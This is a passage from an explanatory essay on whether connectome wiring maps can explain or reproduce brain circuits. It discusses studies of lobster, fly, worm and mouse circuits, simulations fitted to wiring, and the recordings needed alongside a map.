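Even a complete map and a known function may leave more than one possible explanation of how a circuit works. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit from the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion. They kept the layout of the connections the same and varied the strengths of the synapses and the ion channels in each cell.

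About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real lobsters. The successful versions didn't resemble one another much. A synapse or ion channel that was strong in one could be weak in another.

*Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* reports something similar for simulations of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps tell similar experiences apart. Its 47 successful networks had widely different synaptic weights. In one, an entire type of neuron never fired.

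This is discouraging for someone trying to reconstruct a particular animal's circuit, because 98 percent of the lobster circuits had the right layout and still failed to produce a normal rhythm. An engineer has less reason to worry, because any of the 450,000 working versions would do. An engineer who knows what the circuit is supposed to do can also search for a working version by adjusting the unknown values until the circuit does it.

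### A microprocessor with a complete wiring diagram

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether researchers with a complete wiring map could discover a circuit's function from scratch. Their 2017 paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered the Apple I and early Atari games. They knew how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected and could record each one while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

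In one experiment, modeled on how neuroscientists study brain damage, they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two of the games. The transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed do simple operations that the other games happen not to use, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that they were specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

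Jonas and Kording also found many transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and many rhythms in the chip's overall activity. Nothing they found led them to the explanation in an engineering textbook, which divides the chip into parts that store numbers, do arithmetic and decode instructions.

Brains differ from chips, so some methods that fail on a chip might work on a brain. Damage to a particular part of the human brain often causes a particular problem, such as trouble producing speech. The paper also tested methods for interpreting data by hand, not the trained models that came later. *Connectomes*, a review of the field by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), uses the same comparison to make a nearly opposite but compatible point, that nobody could reverse-engineer a microprocessor without its wiring diagram.

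The chip experiment is also relevant to copying a brain, because the games ran on a simulation that enthusiasts had built from photographs of the chip's wiring, not on a physical chip. The simulation worked perfectly without Jonas and Kording's analysis. Copying succeeded because a transistor is a simple switch and engineers knew exactly how it behaves.

### Why neurons are harder to copy than transistors

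Steven Byrnes has collected eight examples of biological detail that would cause problems for anyone trying to copy a brain without understanding it. One involves the hypothalamic neurons that release the hormone oxytocin. While a mother suckles her young, these cells fire together every few minutes, releasing a pulse of oxytocin that makes her milk flow. Researchers spent decades trying to model how the pulses arise from the properties of the individual cells, even though they knew what they were trying to explain and the cells are unusually easy to study.

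In the 2008 model that worked, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the tissue to neighbouring cells. A map of synapses would show none of this. But as with the lobster's rhythm, an engineer could get the same behaviour from a line of code.

Another of his examples is about timing. An animal will avoid a new food in future if it feels sick a few hours after trying it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum traced this to two chemical changes in the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, and one wears off after about three hours, the other after about eight. A modeller who tested the same neurons for a few seconds at a time would miss these changes, and the cells would seem to behave inconsistently.

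Byrnes also describes junctions in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of them sends signals out through a dendrite. His other examples include neurons that store information by changing their gene activity, and receptors that can alter a cell in almost any way over almost any length of time. He suspects there are many such oddities. If so, a team that planned to measure each type of component and then assemble a brain might have as many components to study as there are circuits to understand, and the approach would save no work.

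His main argument doesn't depend on any one of these. When a model of a circuit fails, someone who doesn't know what the circuit is for can't judge which missing details matter, and so can't tell how to fix the model. This is a serious problem for brain emulation, but a much smaller one for learning design principles.

### A whole fly brain made of simple neurons

Given these examples, a very crude model of a fly's brain works surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons using the FlyWire map. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total of its inputs, which decays over time, and fires if the total gets high enough.

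Each simulated neuron has a voltage *v*, which rests at −52 millivolts (mV), and an input *g*, which is zero until other neurons fire. The two change according to

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5

with time in milliseconds. The first equation pushes the voltage up when there is excitatory input and otherwise lets it drift back to −52. The second makes the input fade within a few milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes the input of every neuron it connects to by

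0.275 mV × number of synapses,

which is added for an excitatory neuron and subtracted for an inhibitory one.

The number of synapses and each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter come from FlyWire. Everything else except the 0.275 comes from earlier work on flies. The researchers chose the 0.275 themselves. At that value, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses become active at once.

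When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 fired every time. MN9 helps a fly extend its proboscis (feeding tube). When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring. They then compared the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, both new and from earlier studies.

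| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten known cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of those ten makes the fly extend its proboscis | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing each of five types known to be necessary weakens the response to sugar | 3 of 5 |
| Whether activating each of 106 cell types extends the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| Silencing each of six types weakens the response to water | 5 of 6 |
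| Silencing each of five other types doesn't | 4 of 5 |

The result of 101 out of 106 is less impressive than it looks, because only 14 of those cell types made the flies extend the proboscis. A model that always predicted "no" would have been right 87% of the time. The simulation correctly identified ten of the 14 and wrongly flagged one other cell type, which is still much better than guessing. Over all 164 predictions that the team could check, it was right 91% of the time, or 84% without this set of 106.

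Some of the correct predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these cells would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very concentrated sugar, and experiments confirmed both parts. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly. The second group also seems to excite neurons that inhibit the cell, which the direct connections alone don't show.

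The model was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, probably because the model's neurons are all silent until something excites them. A real neuron may fire constantly, and a signal can then work by silencing it, which the model can't reproduce. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides.

The researchers already knew which neurons detect sugar and which ones move the proboscis, so they didn't learn the circuit's purpose from the map. They used the model to find out what happens between those neurons. Someone who simulated the same brain without those labels would see neurons firing but wouldn't know that the activity had anything to do with food.

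Other predictions from fly wiring have held up. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a simulation of the male fly's nerve cord that identified neurons likely to produce a leg rhythm when a cell type called DNb08 was active. Nobody had tested DNb08 before. When researchers activated it in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically, in a way that differed from walking. In the visual system, the connections of three kinds of Dm3 neuron suggested that these neurons help a fly see shapes, and later recordings supported this.

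Connecting a brain model to a simulated body allows a more demanding test, because the whole animal has to behave properly. Philip Shiu has since moved to Eon Systems, a San Francisco company whose embodied fly attracted attention in 2026. But convincing walking on a screen isn't enough to show that the fly's wiring map produces it. Schons says that walking and grooming in NeuroMechFly, the best-known simulated fly body, come from a mixture of control methods inspired by biology, so the engineers may have supplied much of the skill. A better test is to scramble the connections and see whether the behaviour breaks down, as Shiu's team did with the sugar circuit.

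### A fly's visual system trained to see motion

Shiu's model uses the same kind of neuron throughout, with almost no tuning. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) kept the wiring fixed and used machine learning to find the values missing from the wiring map. This method is probably the most promising way to get from a map to an explanation of what a circuit computes.

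A model of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. To reduce the number of unknown values, the researchers assumed that neurons of the same type are identical. Each type has two unknowns, its resting voltage and how quickly it reacts. Each kind of connection, from one type to another, has one more, the strength of a single synapse. The strength of a whole connection is this value times the number of synapses in the map. That leaves only 734 unknowns, whereas a model with no wiring map would have well over a million.

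The team then trained the network much as developers train an AI system:

1. They played short video clips to the simulated eye and let the signals spread through the network.
2. A small additional network, the decoder, used the activity to estimate how each part of the picture was moving.
3. A program compared the estimate with the true motion, and backpropagation adjusted the 734 values and the decoder to reduce the error.

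The decoder received only the activity at that moment. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the fly network had to make that comparison itself.

The researchers never gave the model any recordings from real flies, so they could use recordings to check it. They trained 50 versions from different starting values and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when the light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The ten versions' typical prediction of which change a cell type responds to was right for all 32 types where the answer was known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion and that the cells feeding into them don't.

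Lappalainen's team repeated the work with less information. When they kept the wiring but set the unknown values at random, the network still predicted which cells prefer brightening and which prefer darkening, but did poorly on the direction of motion. So the wiring, together with which synapses excite and which inhibit, was enough to predict the simpler property. When they kept the training but gave the network only which cell types connect, without the detailed pattern of connections between individual cells, it predicted poorly.

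This second result matters for the claim that a sample of the brain would be enough. A small sample can give a good estimate of how often one type of neuron connects to another, but for this circuit researchers also needed to know how the connections were arranged in space.

On the other hand, the team didn't have a map of the whole circuit. They pieced together a small repeating unit from several local maps and copied it across 721 columns, one for each point in the simulated fly's view. A fraction of the wiring was enough to model the whole circuit because this part of the fly's brain is extremely regular. This is the best working example of the ten percent argument's main idea, but no one thinks the human cortex is as regular as the fly's visual system.

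The researchers also had to choose the task. This was easy for the motion circuit because of decades of earlier experiments. If they had trained the same wiring to recognise faces, they would have found values for the 734 unknowns that fitted that task as well as possible but did not describe a real fly.

### How many neurons researchers have to record

If nobody knows a circuit's task, researchers can fit the missing values to recordings instead, as Creamer did for the worm. They cannot record every neuron in a large brain, so they need to know how few would be enough. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of how many recordings are needed and tested it in simulations.

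They used two artificial networks. One, the "teacher", stood for a real brain circuit, and the other, the "student", for a scientist's model of it. Both had exactly the same connections. In a simple network of this kind, the activity of neuron *i* is

*r*ᵢ = *f*(*g*ᵢ × (sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ over all *j*) + *b*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*, *g*ᵢ is the gain, or how strongly the neuron reacts to its input, *b*ᵢ is a bias that makes it more or less active in general, and *f* is a fixed curve. The student had the teacher's connection strengths but not its gains and biases. The researchers adjusted those until the student matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. Then they checked whether it also matched the neurons it had never seen.

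Wiring alone often doesn't determine a circuit's activity. In a talk on the same theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran says that this holds even for networks that perform a specific task. For example, suppose two identical neurons excite each other through connections of strength 0.5. If their gain is 1, a signal halves each time it passes from one to the other, going from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and soon disappears. If their gain is 2, the signal stays at 1 forever. The circuit can therefore store a signal only in the second case, and a map of the synapses couldn't show which case it was. But a brief recording of one neuron would show this, and would make it possible to predict the other neuron's activity.

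Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that this also works in large networks. With recordings from only a few neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones far better than chance. The minimum number of recorded neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. If five patterns account for all of a circuit's activity, recording a handful of well-chosen neurons can reveal all five, whether the circuit has 500 neurons or 50,000. The theory also identifies which neurons would be most useful to record next.

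Two of the teachers were networks based on real fly connectomes. One controls movement in the larva, and the other tracks which way an adult fly is facing. The second is a good example of low dimensionality, since its main function is to represent a single direction.

Without the connectome, the student failed to predict the unrecorded neurons, partly because it had far more unknowns to fit. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million possible connections but only 2,000 gains and biases. A few recordings can determine the gains and biases but not the connections, so a student without the connectome can match every recorded neuron and still be wrong about the rest.

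The small fraction in this result refers to the neurons that need to be recorded. The student always had the circuit's complete wiring, so the result doesn't show that a tenth of the wiring would be enough. It suggests that a tenth chosen at random would not be, because about 90% of the inputs to each neuron in the sample would come from neurons outside it and be missing from the sum in the equation. A complete map of one self-contained circuit would avoid most of this problem, which is another reason to choose regions carefully.

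The simulations are also a best case because the teacher and the student followed the same kind of equation, so the student could always represent the right answer. No equation of this kind describes a real neuron exactly, and the worm's neuropeptides wouldn't appear in the connection strengths. Low dimensionality also may not hold for general intelligence. A circuit that tracks direction has one simple job, but a person can drive, argue and do algebra. A recording made during one of these activities might miss patterns that appear only in the others.

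### What has to accompany a map

In every success so far, researchers needed more than the wiring. They used predicted neurotransmitters or gene activity to tell which synapses excite and which inhibit. They also needed to know the circuit's function or have recordings from a living animal. Before most of these maps existed, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) argued in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that even the best data on connections leave too many possibilities for a realistic network model, so modellers have to narrow them down using what they know about the brain's activity.

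The worm results suggest adding a map of neuropeptides and their receptors to the wiring diagram, which a molecularly annotated connectome could include. Researchers also have to test the model by silencing or activating neurons, because a model can match all the existing data for the wrong reasons.

Most of this is much harder to get for people than for flies. According to Schons, researchers have recorded about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 50% in the worm, 2% in a mouse and 1% in an adult fly. For humans the share is practically zero. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory suggests that a small share could be enough, but the recordings should come from the same tissue as the map. The MICrONS project got both from one mouse, but nobody recorded the neurons in the human sample H01 before surgeons removed it. Researchers can also switch particular cell types on and off with light in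 specially bred flies, but no one will breed people for this purpose.

An engineer who only wants ideas can do without some of this, because an idea could be useful even if it is wrong about the brain. If a wiring diagram suggests a new way to store memories, the quickest test is to build it into an AI system and see whether the system improves.

### From innate fly circuits to learned cortex

The fly circuits that researchers have modelled successfully are mostly innate, and they do jobs that biologists had already identified. Both facts made the work easier. Because evolution had set most of the wiring, neurons of one type were similar enough that researchers could give them the same values in a model, and results from one fly applied to others.

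The innate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem should be the closest human equivalent of the fly's taste circuit. But the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, which Shiu's model leaves out, and the wiring of its oxytocin neurons did little to explain what they do. A map of these regions would therefore need molecular labels more than the map of the fly's circuit did.

The cortex is a harder case. If much of its wiring records what an individual has learned, two neurons of the same type may have completely different jobs, depending on which connections experience has strengthened. Lappalainen's shortcut of giving all neurons of a type the same values would lose those differences. Some connections on a map may also do nothing, since The Transmitter reports that mice seem to have many synapses that carry no signal. Nobody knows what task a given cubic millimetre of human cortex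 performs, so researchers wouldn't know what to train the model to do.

Researchers have made some progress in predicting activity in the mouse cortex. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of about 67,000 neurons from the primary visual cortex. They combined wiring from electron microscopy with measurements of synapses, individual cells and activity in living mice. Although they trained the model only on responses to brief displays of moving stripes, it also gave realistic responses to natural scenes. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests whether models can predict what happens when researchers use light to interfere with a mouse's neurons. Ordinary artificial networks did this badly even when they fitted the original recordings. Adding some features of real cortex, such as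 separate excitatory and inhibitory cells with structured connections, improved the predictions.

These results suggest that the method can work in cortex, at least for a sensory area that neuroscientists have studied for sixty years. They don't require a complete map either, since the second study used only general facts about how cortical neurons connect. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes networks that started from wiring patterns in the MICrONS mouse data and did better on simple decision tasks than networks without those patterns. This is a small piece of evidence that cortical wiring can improve a machine's performance, though the comparison was only with other small networks.

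None of these models learns as an animal does. The connections in Shiu's model never change. Lappalainen and Ito used training to find values that nobody had measured, which then stayed fixed. A perfect model of this kind, fitted to an adult's cortex, would reproduce what that person could already do but could not learn anything new.

To find the cortex's learning algorithm, researchers who record neural activity while animals learn could also measure how individual synapses grow or shrink, then test which learning rule best predicts those changes. Wiring maps of animals at different ages or with different training would also help.
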